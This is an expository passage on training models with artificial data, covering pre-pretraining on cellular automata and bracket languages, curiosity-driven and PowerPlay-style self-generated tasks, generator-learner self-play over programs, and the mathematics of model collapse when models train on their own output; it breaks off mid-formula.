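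A model first trained on 164 million automaton tokens even beat one first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final perplexity was 5% lower, and it converged 1.4 times faster. Every model then trained on some nine billion tokens of web text, so starting with text mostly gave a model a head start on what it would learn anyway. The result therefore doesn't make automata a better training source than text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network starting on text learns shallow word patterns first, whereas one starting on automata has to look for a hidden rule from the beginning.

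The gains on benchmarks were smaller and less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, which was not statistically significantly different from the result with a first phase on brackets. With a single attempt, the score rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, were not significantly higher than an ordinary model's. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one.

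### What carries over

To find out where the useful learning was stored, Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network to random values before the main training. Resetting the attention layers did the most damage. Keeping the automaton-trained weights in the other main layers, which process each position separately, hurt the learning of web text. Jiang and colleagues, who used different artificial data, found that attention mattered more for pure code but the other layers mattered more for natural language. Where the useful learning is stored therefore seems to depend on both the artificial data and the task.

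Part of what models learn is probably the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and looks at what came after it. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads with this pattern in automaton-trained networks as in untrained ones. This shows that training on automata can produce induction heads without language, but not that it does so better than training on text, which also produces them. The gain came from more than the size of the starting weights. In a test with 400 million weights, copying only simple statistics of the automaton-trained weights reduced perplexity from 17.83 to 17.77, while copying the weights themselves reduced it to 16.32.

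The best complexity also varied with the main training data. Web text benefited most from automata whose output gzip compressed to more than 50% of its original size, and code from those in the 30% to 40% range. Similarly, gzip compresses the web text and mathematics to 60% to 70% of their original size and the code to 32%. Choosing automata whose output is about as compressible as the main training data is a plausible rule, but the evidence for it comes from very few datasets. Compressibility also doesn't fully explain which automata help. Results kept improving as more data was added from automata with two states, which tend to produce simpler sequences, but levelled off with data from those with ten or 15 states.

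It is uncertain how long the advantage lasts. Bloem's models lost most of it. In Lee and colleagues' longest run, with 3 billion weights and 98 billion tokens of text, the gap in perplexity held steady to the end, but no run came near the trillions of tokens used to train leading models. Model size had no consistent effect. On one text collection, the improvement grew from 4% to 6% between models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion weights. On another, it was 8.6% for the best model with 400 million weights and 5.8% with 3 billion.

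Shinnick and colleagues also tested the stack exercises at different points in training on web text. The exercises helped most at the start, less in the middle, and gave no average benefit after the text phase, even at the best learning rate tested. If this holds for larger models and other exercises, a finished language model can't gain the same advantage by generating such exercises for itself.

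The artificial data are therefore best described as giving models a head start. They contain no facts about the world, and they made up less than 0.2% of the training in the 98-billion-token run. They left the networks with mechanisms for tracking and combining earlier information, which made later learning faster and sometimes better, but the networks rarely gained finished skills. Nested brackets greatly improved performance on the memory test, but the networks were also trained on the test task. A model trained on automaton data solved fewer than one in 20 school mathematics problems at the first attempt.

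People also chose these sources, and judged them by how much they helped with natural data or human-designed tasks. They had to choose how much of the data to use, too. Hu and colleagues' smaller models did best with about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, and training further on the same language made them worse at learning text later. A fixed generator keeps producing the same kind of exercise after the learner has stopped benefiting from it. Cowsik and colleagues tried to avoid this with an adaptive generator, which changes the data as the learner improves.

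## Can a learner find useful training data starting from nothing?

A generator that adapts to its learner needs a way to tell which data will be useful next. If the loop starts from nothing, the generator can't use human text or test questions, so it has to rely on measurements of the learner. The learner's loss on new data is easy to measure, but a high loss can mean either that the data contain a pattern the learner hasn't found yet or that they contain no pattern.

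### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

Researchers met this problem early in work on artificial curiosity, which tries to make an agent explore even when nobody has set it a goal. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a 1990 system that rewarded an agent for observations its predictor got wrong. In follow-up work in 1991, researchers pointed out that such an agent will concentrate on noise, because its errors there never shrink.

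The remedy is to reward improvement. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps training a compressor on it. Whenever the compressor gets better, the agent earns the number of bits saved:

$$r = C_{\text{old}}(h)-C_{\text{new}}(h),$$

where $C(h)$ is the number of bits that a version of the compressor needs for the stored history $h$. Both versions have to compress the same history. Otherwise the agent could appear to improve just by moving on to easier data.

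Some invented figures show how this differs from rewarding difficulty:

| Data | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A new but regular pattern | 800 | 300 | 500 |

A reward for difficulty would rank the noise first, but a reward for progress gives the agent nothing for either the noise or the dark room. It also stops rewarding the pattern once the compressor has fully learned it, so the agent then has to look for something else.

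Measuring progress on the whole history takes a lot of computation, so the 1991 system estimated it with a second network, which learned to predict how much the predictor would change. Noise pushed the predictor's weights in different directions at different times and moved them little in the long run, so the second network learned to predict little change from noise.

A version from 1997 came closer to a learner generating its own data. Two modules wrote programs and bet on what would happen when the programs ran. If their bets disagreed, running the program settled the matter. A module could win only if it had learned a regularity that its opponent hadn't.

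Schmidhuber assumes that explaining past data better helps an agent with tasks that people give it later. This is plausible for an agent that observes the real world, where the same regularities keep turning up. It is less obvious for a system that studies only its own programs, because it could keep getting better at explaining patterns that occur nowhere else.

### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, applied a similar idea to skills. Most search methods take a problem and look for a solution. PowerPlay searches for a pair, consisting of a new task and a change to the problem solver, and accepts the pair if it can show three things:

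1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every task accepted earlier.

The search tries pairs roughly in order of how short they are to describe and how quick they are to check, so the system adds the simplest task it can't yet do. Copying an input to the output might be acceptable at first. Once the solver can copy anything, further copying tasks fail the first condition. A new task can also be to do an old one faster or with less memory.

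Schmidhuber argues that searching for tasks and solutions together can be easier than searching for solutions alone, because the system is free to pick a problem with an easy solution. The third condition can take the most computation to check, since a change to the solver might damage any of its earlier skills. Dividing the solver into modules reduces this work, because the system then has to retest only the tasks that depend on the changed part.

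PowerPlay guarantees that the list of solved tasks grows, but the tasks may be useless. For example, storing an arbitrary short string and printing it on request meets all three conditions. The preference for brief descriptions disfavors long strings, but it doesn't rule out an endless supply of small, unrelated tricks. Schmidhuber hopes these skills will transfer to outside problems, because infants reuse what they learn in play.

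### One round of self-play

Cowsik and colleagues put the question of transfer to a direct test. Their generator and learner are transformers of the same design, and both start with random weights. Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes new programs, 1,024 of them per round in the main experiments. The system adds mutated and replayed programs from earlier rounds.
2. A universal machine runs every program and records the bytes it prints.
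3. The learner takes one training step on predicting those bytes.
4. The generator takes a training step that makes high-reward programs more likely.

This machine, like the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used, can run any string of instructions. Its memory is a ring, so a program can't run off the end. The machine stops programs that take too long. One instruction reads a random byte, so a single program can produce many different outputs.

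The generator can also use ten one-letter shortcuts for common combinations of instructions. For example, `L` empties the current cell and adds three times its value to the next one. The program `+[.L>]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints the cell, applies `L` and moves one cell to the right. It prints 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, with values wrapping around at 256.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs for how hard their output was to predict. The instruction that reads random bytes makes this reward easy to exploit. Suppose a program alternates between counting upwards and printing a random byte. A learner that predicts the counting perfectly still needs 8 bits to encode each random byte, or 4 bits per byte of output on average, however long it trains. The generator could therefore collect a high reward forever by adding noise to simple programs.

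### The reward

The reward they chose depends on where the learner's weights have been moving. For each weight $\theta_j$, the gradient $\partial\mathcal L(y_i)/\partial\theta_j$ measures how quickly the loss on the output $y_i$ would change if that weight rose slightly. The reward for program $i$ is

$$r_i=\Big|\sum_j P_j\;\frac{\partial \mathcal L(y_i)}{\partial\theta_j}\;\big(\theta_j^{\text{half}}-\theta_j^{\text{now}}\big)\Big|,$$

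where $\theta^{\text{half}}$ holds the weights from halfway through training so far. In round 1,000, for instance, the comparison is with round 500. The factor $P_j$ comes from AdamW, the algorithm that trains the learner, and reduces the influence of weights whose gradients are usually large.

Suppose a learner has only two weights, and both factors $P_j$ are 1. If the first weight has risen by 2 since the halfway point and the second hasn't moved, the bracketed term is −2 for the first weight and 0 for the second.

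| Output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a pattern the learner has been picking up | (−0.5, 0.1) | 1 |
| Already mastered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Noise | (0, −3) | 0 |

The noise has the largest gradient, but the weight it acts on has not changed lastingly. Cowsik and colleagues expect the same in real networks because the effects of reusable patterns add up over many rounds, while those of noise tend to cancel. The 1991 curiosity system relied on the same difference.

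The vertical bars remove the sign, so an output with the gradient (0.5, 0) also earns 1, even though continuing in the same direction would make the learner worse at predicting it. The reward therefore measures how strongly the learner's recent learning affects its ability to predict an output, whether it helps or hurts. Keeping the sign made results slightly better on text and C code and slightly worse on the other natural data.

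A penalty discourages the generator from straying too far from a random distribution over programs, in which all 19 possible tokens (eight instructions, ten shortcuts and an end marker) are equally likely. Each extra token makes a particular program 19 times less likely under this distribution, so short programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction.

Mutation helps the system explore by changing, adding or deleting one token in a program that earned a reward before. To avoid endlessly copying one successful type of program, the system sorts programs into up to 36 groups by length and loop nesting depth, keeps the best eight in each, and picks groups evenly. Stored rewards shrink by 3% a round because the learner may have nothing left to learn from a program that taught it a lot 100 rounds ago.

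Replay guards against forgetting. The system takes programs at random from earlier rounds and runs them again with new random bytes. The generator also practises writing the programs that earned the most reward. Unlike PowerPlay, the system never checks that the learner has kept its old skills, but replay takes much less computation than retesting all of them.

### Does the reward do the work?

Cowsik and colleagues compared several rewards using learners with 1 million weights. The table shows the loss, in bits per byte, of the averaged predictions of up to four learners on three kinds of natural data. Assigning equal probability to every byte would give a loss of 8 bits per byte.

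| Reward | Web text | Melodies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| Rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
| Movement over the last round only | 6.39 | 3.35 | 7.22 |
| Actual fall in loss after one step | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| No generator, only random programs | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 |
| Full reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 11.00 | 10.59 |

The fall in loss after one step is the most literal form of compression progress, and it did poorly as a reward. One step may be too short to separate learning from chance, since a reward that looked back over one round also did much worse than one that looked back over half the run. Both short-term rewards were unstable, with some runs failing badly, so the table doesn't rule out compression progress measured over longer periods.

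More surprisingly, the version with shuffled rewards kept about three quarters of the improvement over random programs on text and melodies, even though shuffling breaks the connection between a program and its usefulness. On images it kept only about a third. The correct reward clearly helps, but other parts of the system must contribute a lot. Mutation may be one of them, because picking evenly among the groups favours deeply nested programs regardless of their rewards, and random sampling rarely produces such programs.

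The generator does get better at writing training data. To test this, Cowsik and colleagues built fixed collections of about 4 million programs from generators saved up to various points in the run, and trained a new learner on each. Collections that included programs from later generators had higher epiplexity, and learners trained on them predicted text, audio and images better. Since these learners had not been part of the original run, the later programs must have been more useful in general, not just suited to one learner.

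Some of the programs printed familiar mathematical sequences. The researchers searched the saved programs for five families:

| Sequence | First found in self-play | Expected with random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as 1, 3, 5, 7 | Round 0 | About round 105 |
| Geometric, such as 1, 3, 9, 27 | Round 256 | After round 53,000 |
| Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic | Round 512 | After round 53,000 |

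In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the previous two. A search through 164 million random programs found no member of the last four families, so the table gives only a lower limit for them. Self-play may have found them earlier than shown, because the researchers saved programs only every 256 rounds. They haven't tested whether these particular sequences helped the learner predict natural data.

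### What the learner could do

For each amount of computation, Cowsik and colleagues took the lowest loss they had found on each dataset across different model sizes, training lengths and numbers of models averaged together. They then fitted a power law,

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-b},$$

where $C$ is the computation used, $E$ is a floor that more computation can't lower, and $b$ determines how fast the rest of the loss falls. The losses on text, code, images, speech and melodies all followed such curves. The table compares the fitted exponents with published ones for models trained directly on that kind of data.

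| Data | Self-play | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Melodies | 0.249 | None found |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The comparison is rough because the published figures come from different models and datasets, and some are conversions from other formulas. The fits can also be sensitive to details. The exponent for the same images was 0.066 when the researchers stored the red, green and blue values of each pixel side by side instead of in separate blocks. The DNA figure needs particular caution because the files contain only eight different byte values, and a learner can cut its loss from 8 bits to 3 by learning only that.

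Training on a fixed supply of random programs led to much slower improvement, although both methods could in principle reach the same programs. The random grammars beat self-play on text and code but not on images or sound, probably because people had designed them with a nested structure that suits language.

The learner also picked up in-context learning. After enough examples, it was almost always right at reversing strings, simulating a stack and looking up items. When adding two bytes, it first guessed common values, then copied numbers from the prompt, then became much less confident after several wrong answers. After about four examples, it got part of the sum right. In 37 + 22, for example, 37 is two sixteens plus 5, and 22 is one sixteen plus 6. The learner first got the 11 left over, and after about eight examples it also got the three sixteens, which gives 59. Learners trained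 on random programs showed little sign of in-context learning.

These are real abilities, but the learner still predicted text poorly. The 5.34 bits per byte in the comparison of rewards is about twice what gzip needs for Wikipedia. Those learners had only 1 million weights, and larger ones did better, but the shape of the curve does not show how good the predictions are to begin with.

### What further progress would cost

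The exponent makes it possible to estimate the cost of improving further. Only the part of the loss above the floor, $A\,C^{-b}$, can fall. For text, ten times the computation multiplies this part by

$$10^{-0.123}\approx0.75,$$

so it removes about 25% of the reducible loss. Halving it requires

$$2^{1/0.123}\approx 280$$

times the computation, and halving it again requires another factor of 280, or about 78,000 in all. Removing 90% would take some 135 million times the original computation. If a learner had a loss of 5 bits per byte and a floor of 3, the first 280-fold increase would bring it down to 4.

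By the same calculation, the published exponents for text imply a factor of between about 1,100 and 1.9 million for each halving, so self-play compares well on this measure. Each factor refers to the loss above that method's own floor, so a system that quickly approaches a high floor can still predict worse than one that slowly approaches a low floor. The estimate also assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the models that Cowsik and colleagues trained.

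### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain the higher floor by dividing what a model learns into two parts. A standard formula for training on natural data has one term for the number of weights $N$ and one for the amount of data. They split the data term in two:

$$L=E+k_1N^{-\alpha}+k_2D_c^{-\beta}+k_3D_u^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $D_c$ is the amount of contingent information the model has received, such as the spelling of English words, and $D_u$ is the amount of universal structure. $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are constants.

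Self-play supplies universal structure but no contingent information, so the third term never shrinks and becomes part of the minimum loss. Suppose that for some text the unavoidable loss is 1 bit per byte, missing facts add 2.5 bits, missing universal structure adds 1.5, and the model is large enough that the second term is negligible. The total loss is then 5 bits per byte, which unlimited self-play could reduce to 3.5 at best.

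A learner can still pick up facts from the passage it is reading. With an unlimited context, it could in principle learn everything it needs about English that way, and the floor might disappear. But a context of 4,096 bytes holds only about 700 English words.

If the supply of universal structure grows as a power of the training time $T$, $D_u\propto T^{\eta}$, the last term falls as $T^{-\gamma\eta}$, and the formula gives a power law like the ones in the experiments. Natural data supply both kinds of information, and the term that falls more slowly eventually determines the measured exponent. If one term falls as $D^{-0.1}$ and the other as $D^{-0.3}$, a thousandfold increase in data halves the first and cuts the second to an eighth, so with enough data most of the remaining loss comes from the first.

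Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data, since self-play improves at a similar rate without any natural data. But the similar rates could be a coincidence, because the exponent $\eta$ describes how quickly this particular generator finds structure, and nothing about web text determines it. Testing the idea would require measuring $D_c$ and $D_u$ separately, and the experiments only infer them from the loss. The formula also assumes that the two kinds of learning simply add up, although a model may need some facts before a general pattern becomes useful. For example, knowing that brackets close helps only once the model has learned which symbols are brackets.

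### How close to nothing was the start?

The networks never trained on natural data, but natural data influenced the design. Cowsik and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings on web text and DNA. They chose the reward after trying several at small scale, and their published comparison scores the candidates on natural data. The ten shortcuts stand for combinations common in human-written programs, and early tests suggested that these shortcuts made self-play more efficient.

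Little information entered this way. Picking the best of 1,000 combinations of settings conveys at most about 10 bits, far too little to store English vocabulary. But a small choice can have a large effect, as the reversed reward showed. The experiments are good evidence that a system can learn transferable patterns without training on natural data, but weaker evidence that it could do so without people using natural data to check whether the design works.

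Model size is a more serious limit. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, while Chinchilla, the text model that compressed images and speech, had 70 billion. Cowsik and colleagues think larger models may need a richer programming language, in which the generator can build up reusable parts. In the present language, the generator must write out a 30-instruction routine in full every time it uses it, unless one of the ten shortcuts covers it.

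### Does it help later training?

Self-play might still be valuable as pre-pretraining. Cowsik and colleagues continued training a self-play learner with 24.4 million weights on natural data, alongside a network with the same architecture that started from random weights. On recordings of environmental sounds, the self-play learner finished training after 320 million tokens and the other network after 496 million. On images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The self-play learner was ahead throughout on text too, but by the end of training the gap in loss had shrunk a lot on all three kinds of data.

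The savings don't include the tokens used in self-play. The main runs allowed up to 34 billion tokens for the learner, about 200 times the roughly 170 million that self-play saved on sounds or images. Cowsik and colleagues argue that many later runs could share one self-play model. On these figures, about 200 runs would have to share it to make up for the learner's tokens, and more once the generator's are counted.

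Two papers from October 2026 are relevant to this result, although neither repeats the self-play experiments. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) also adapts the source of artificial data, but scores it by how well a network trained on that data then learns natural data. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrites a data-generating program. The system trains a network on the new program's output, fine-tunes a copy on the target data, and keeps the rewrite only if the copy does at least as well as the best so far.

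After ten rounds, the programs beat hand-written ones on stories, encyclopedia articles and two collections of code. Networks reached the same perplexity with 9% to 33% fewer fine-tuning steps. The search contributed, since the final programs also beat the language model's first attempt. This supports adapting the data to the learner, but it is not evidence that a learner can start from nothing, because the language model had learned from human text and saw samples of the target data. The networks were also tiny, with 0.69 million weights, and their lead shrank with further training. On one of the code collections, a network with no artificial training did equally well after 10,000 steps.

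Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) are more critical of the whole approach in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They tested fixed sources, including nested brackets and the neural cellular automata of Lee and colleagues. With the original settings, they reproduced most of the benefit of the automata, a 5.4% reduction in perplexity. They then made the random starting values that represent each token much smaller. This improved the models both with and without artificial training, but the one without it improved more. The difference disappeared, because part of the earlier benefit had come from comparing against a badly initialised network.

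With a fixed computing budget, using between 1% and 10% of it on artificial data never gave a lower loss than using all of it on natural text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the network had to train on them repeatedly. When the artificial training was added on top of the normal budget, brackets and automata helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion. The networks also lost what they had learned from the artificial data once they moved on to text. Mixing the two throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the prediction of text.

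These tests didn't include self-play, and adaptive data might do better than the fixed sources. But the natural datasets in the self-play experiments each held only 146 to 255 million tokens, close to the sizes at which Stern and colleagues still found a benefit from extra artificial training. Cowsik and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for the two starting points, which makes their comparison fairer, but they didn't give the network that started from random weights the computing time that self-play had used.

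## What happens when a model is trained on its own unselected output?

In Cowsik and colleagues' system, a machine runs the generator's programs, and the learner trains on the results. In a simpler loop without the machine, a model writes text, a new model trains on all of it, and that model writes the text for the next one. Nobody selects the good passages, and nothing outside the models corrects errors. Such a loop can end in model collapse, and the mechanism is easiest to see in a model with only two parameters.

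### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and fit a new curve with the same mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) as those numbers. This is a maximum likelihood fit, meaning that it gives the data the highest possible probability, which is also the goal of a language model's training. We then draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, fit again, and repeat.

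Suppose the current curve has mean $m$ and variance $V$, and each batch has $n$ samples.

1. Measured from $m$, the samples have an average squared distance of $V$, in expectation.
2. The fit measures from the samples' own average instead, which misses $m$ slightly. The expected square of this miss is $V/n$.
3. Measuring from the samples' own average lowers the average squared distance by exactly the square of the miss.

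The expected variance of the next curve is therefore

$$V-\frac{V}{n}=V\Big(1-\frac1n\Big).$$

With 100 samples, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 generations, an average of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, is left. The median run keeps only about 13%, but a few runs keep most of their variance by chance, which raises the average.

The mean also drifts from its original value. It is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance) after one fit and by about 0.8 after 100 generations, by which point the curve is also too narrow.

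Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. A quantity that alternately gains and loses 10% shrinks by 1% every two steps, since $1.1\times0.9=0.99$, and random gains and losses in the variance have the same effect. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that even with this correction the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

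### Keeping the old samples

Now suppose that each new batch joins a pool of all the earlier ones, including the original data, and that each fit uses the whole pool. At step $k$ the pool contains $k$ batches, of which one is new. Let $m$ and $V$ be the mean and variance of the old pool. The curve that produced the new batch was fitted to that pool, so it has the same mean and variance.

1. Measured from $m$, the old samples have an average squared distance of exactly $V$, and the new ones match this in expectation.
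2. The new batch's average misses $m$ by an amount whose expected square is $V/n$, as before. But the batch is only $1/k$ of the pool, so it moves the pool's average only $1/k$ as far. The expected square of the move is $V/(nk^2)$.
3. Measuring from the pool's new average lowers the variance by that amount.

The expected variance is now

$$V\Big(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\Big).$$

The losses at successive steps are 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on. After 100 generations, about 98% of the variance is left, although 99% of the pool is synthetic. About 98% would remain even if the run never ended, because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this sum and extends the result to a wider range of models.

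Some variations on the example help to separate the causes:

| Data used for each fit | Variance left after 100 generations | Variance left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Newest 100 samples | 37% | None |
| Newest batch only, with batch $k$ growing as $k^{1.1}$ | 96% | 90% |
| 100 samples drawn from the whole pool | 97% | 97% |
| Whole pool | 98% | 98% |
| Whole pool, but each new batch has 10% too little variance | 65% | None |

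In the third row, each fit uses only 100 samples from the pool and does nearly as well, so accumulation doesn't work only because each fit gets more data. The second row is based on a scheme in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), in which each generation discards the old data but draws a larger batch than the last. This also prevents collapse if the batches grow fast enough, though by generation 100 they are 158 times their original size.

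The last row matters most for language models. Software that generates text often favours probable words, so the output has less variety than the model's probabilities imply. Keeping old data dilutes this bias but doesn't remove it. Step $k$ loses about $0.1/k$ of the variance, and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit, so the variance shrinks towards zero.

### Church towers and jackrabbits

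In a Nature paper, Shumailov and colleagues reported the first widely known result on model collapse. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data.

Early collapse can happen in a dataset of any size. Suppose a model reproduces every frequency in its training text exactly, and a sentence occurs there once. A synthetic corpus of the same size has a 37% chance of not containing the sentence, after which no later model can recover it. The chance of loss within ten generations is 84%, or 42% for a sentence that starts with five copies. These figures are the same for a million sentences and for a trillion, because they depend on how many copies of the sentence there are at the start, not on the size of the corpus.

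Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. Training it on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token passage in the training text. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

When the training data included none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about the architects of medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage on church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Penalizing repeated phrases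 doubled the perplexity.

In another version, each generation's data included a random 10% of the original text, and the damage was minor. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison isn't clean. The loop wasn't fully closed in either version, because every prompt came from a real article. But the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the output was narrower than random samples would have been. The experiment shows degradation, but it doesn't separate the effect of repeated training from the effect of beam search.

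### Replacing data or adding to it

The *Nature* paper mostly studied models trained on data that replaced the earlier training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* found the same in three further settings: normal distributions in several dimensions, fine-tuned language models, and kernel density estimation, which builds a distribution by placing a small bump on each data point. *Collapse or Thrive* confirmed that full replacement led to collapse in all three settings.

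Accumulating data prevents collapse only under further assumptions, though. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it works for maximum likelihood under standard conditions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The number of samples per generation has to grow only very slowly with the number of generations. But the paper also constructs cases in which maximum likelihood would find the right answer from real data but collapses arbitrarily quickly on accumulated synthetic data. These cases are artificial, and nobody has worked out exactly which conditions rule them out.

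*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* It concludes that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share goes to zero. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* is concerned with errors that grow without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* also counts a fixed error that more data can't remove. Suppose a synthetic source has a mean that is 0.1 too high and supplies 10% of the data. The estimated mean will then be 0.01 too high however much data one collects in the same proportions, but this error won't grow with each generation.

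The effect of model size is less settled. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that larger models degrade more if the synthetic data differ greatly from the real data, but that this trend can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

### How little outside data is enough?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; a version appeared in Physical Review Letters in 2026) studies exponential families, a class of simple models that includes the normal distribution and the biased coin. In each generation, the model trains on $M$ of its own samples and $m$ samples from outside. With $m=0$ and maximum likelihood, these models always collapse. Adding a single outside sample per generation ($m=1$) may prevent collapse, even if $M$ is very large.

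A coin makes clear what this means. The model's only parameter is its probability of heads. If it trains only on its own flips, the probability wanders until a batch comes up all heads or all tails, and then it can never change again. A real flip in every generation prevents it from getting stuck. In the long run, with $q$ as the true source, the chance of finding the model at the parameter value $\theta$ follows

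$$p(\theta)\propto e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)},$$

where the KL divergence is in natural-logarithm units and $\theta$ is the logarithm of the odds of heads. For a fair coin and $m=1$, this formula makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. The model has avoided collapse, but it is useless as a description of the coin.

More outside data brings the loop's estimate closer to the truth. Its typical error is about 0.11 with ten real flips per generation and 0.035 with a hundred. With $m$ real flips per generation, the loop is roughly as accurate as an estimate from $2m$ real flips, however long it runs. After 1,000 generations with ten flips each, an estimate from all 10,000 real flips would be accurate to within about 0.005. The loop loses nearly all the information in those flips because it keeps discarding old data.

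A prior, meaning a built-in preference for some parameter values, can also prevent collapse, but not always. Jangjoo and colleagues found that for the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, the model still collapsed to zero with a natural choice of prior. One outside sample per generation prevented this.

Jangjoo and colleagues write that one outside data point can prevent collapse, but that the effect depends on the model and on the outside data. They add that large neural networks, which have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes, operate under very different conditions. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) makes the broader claim that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". According to King's College London, the team has since seen a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann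 machines, a simple type of neural network, but has not yet tested larger networks.

Keeping a model close to its source takmore than keeping it from getting stuck. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that a model stays within a bounded distance of a stable point if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), by contrast, describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible. This holds for a coin model that has lost all its tails and trains only on its own flips. If real flips return to the training data, the next real tail raises the model's probability of tails above zero again.

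### Ignoring what the model already predicts

Another remedy changes the loss instead of the data. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ForTIFAI* that fine-tuned models give unusually high probabilities to text they wrote themselves. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores every token to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. Training then concentrates on less predictable tokens, which are more likely to come from rare material. npj Artificial Intelligence later published the study (Parker 2026, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*).

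The experiments used models with about a billion weights in a loop meant to resemble the changing web. At each of six stages, the current model regenerated all the earlier text, and the researchers added a batch of new human text. The share of human-written text fell from 100% to about 15%.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues report that a model trained with their new loss function tolerates more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. They measured this by testing how well a model remembers facts from a passage it has repeatedly regenerated. Accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second regeneration with ordinary training, and after about three regenerations with the new loss. In their conclusion, they give a smaller factor of 1.7.

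The benchmark results are less impressive. A Llama model trained on clean Wikipedia text averaged 65.9% with the ordinary loss and 67.8% with the new one. After five rounds of training on synthetic data, the averages were 59.4% and 61.1%. Both fell 6 to 7 points, so the new loss produced a better model but did not slow its decline on these tests. It did slow the drift in how often the models used each token.

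The threshold is also hard to choose. In a bell-curve simulation, a threshold of 0.85 delayed collapse substantially, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. Someone who no longer has the original data can't easily tell which threshold gives the right amount of variety.

### Why imitation has no direction

To bootstrap general ability, a loop has to improve the model, not just prevent its collapse. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that nothing in imitation alone would make the model improve.

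Suppose the current model has the distribution $Q$, and a successor $R$ trains on unlimited samples from it. The successor's average loss is lowest when the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$ is zero, which happens only if $R=Q$, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the current model.

With limited samples the copy isn't exact. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ, and show that each generation of $N$ samples multiplies it by $1-1/N$ on average. This is the same factor as for the bell curve. For the source that emits A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, diversity starts at 66% and averages 24% after 100 generations of 100 samples. The probability of each letter stays the same on average over many runs, but each run drifts towards printing one letter forever, which doesn't improve the model.

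Outside correction gives the loop a direction. Let a share $\alpha_t$ of the training distribution come from a fixed outside source $P$ at step $t$:

$$Q_{t+1}=\alpha_tP+(1-\alpha_t)Q_t.$$

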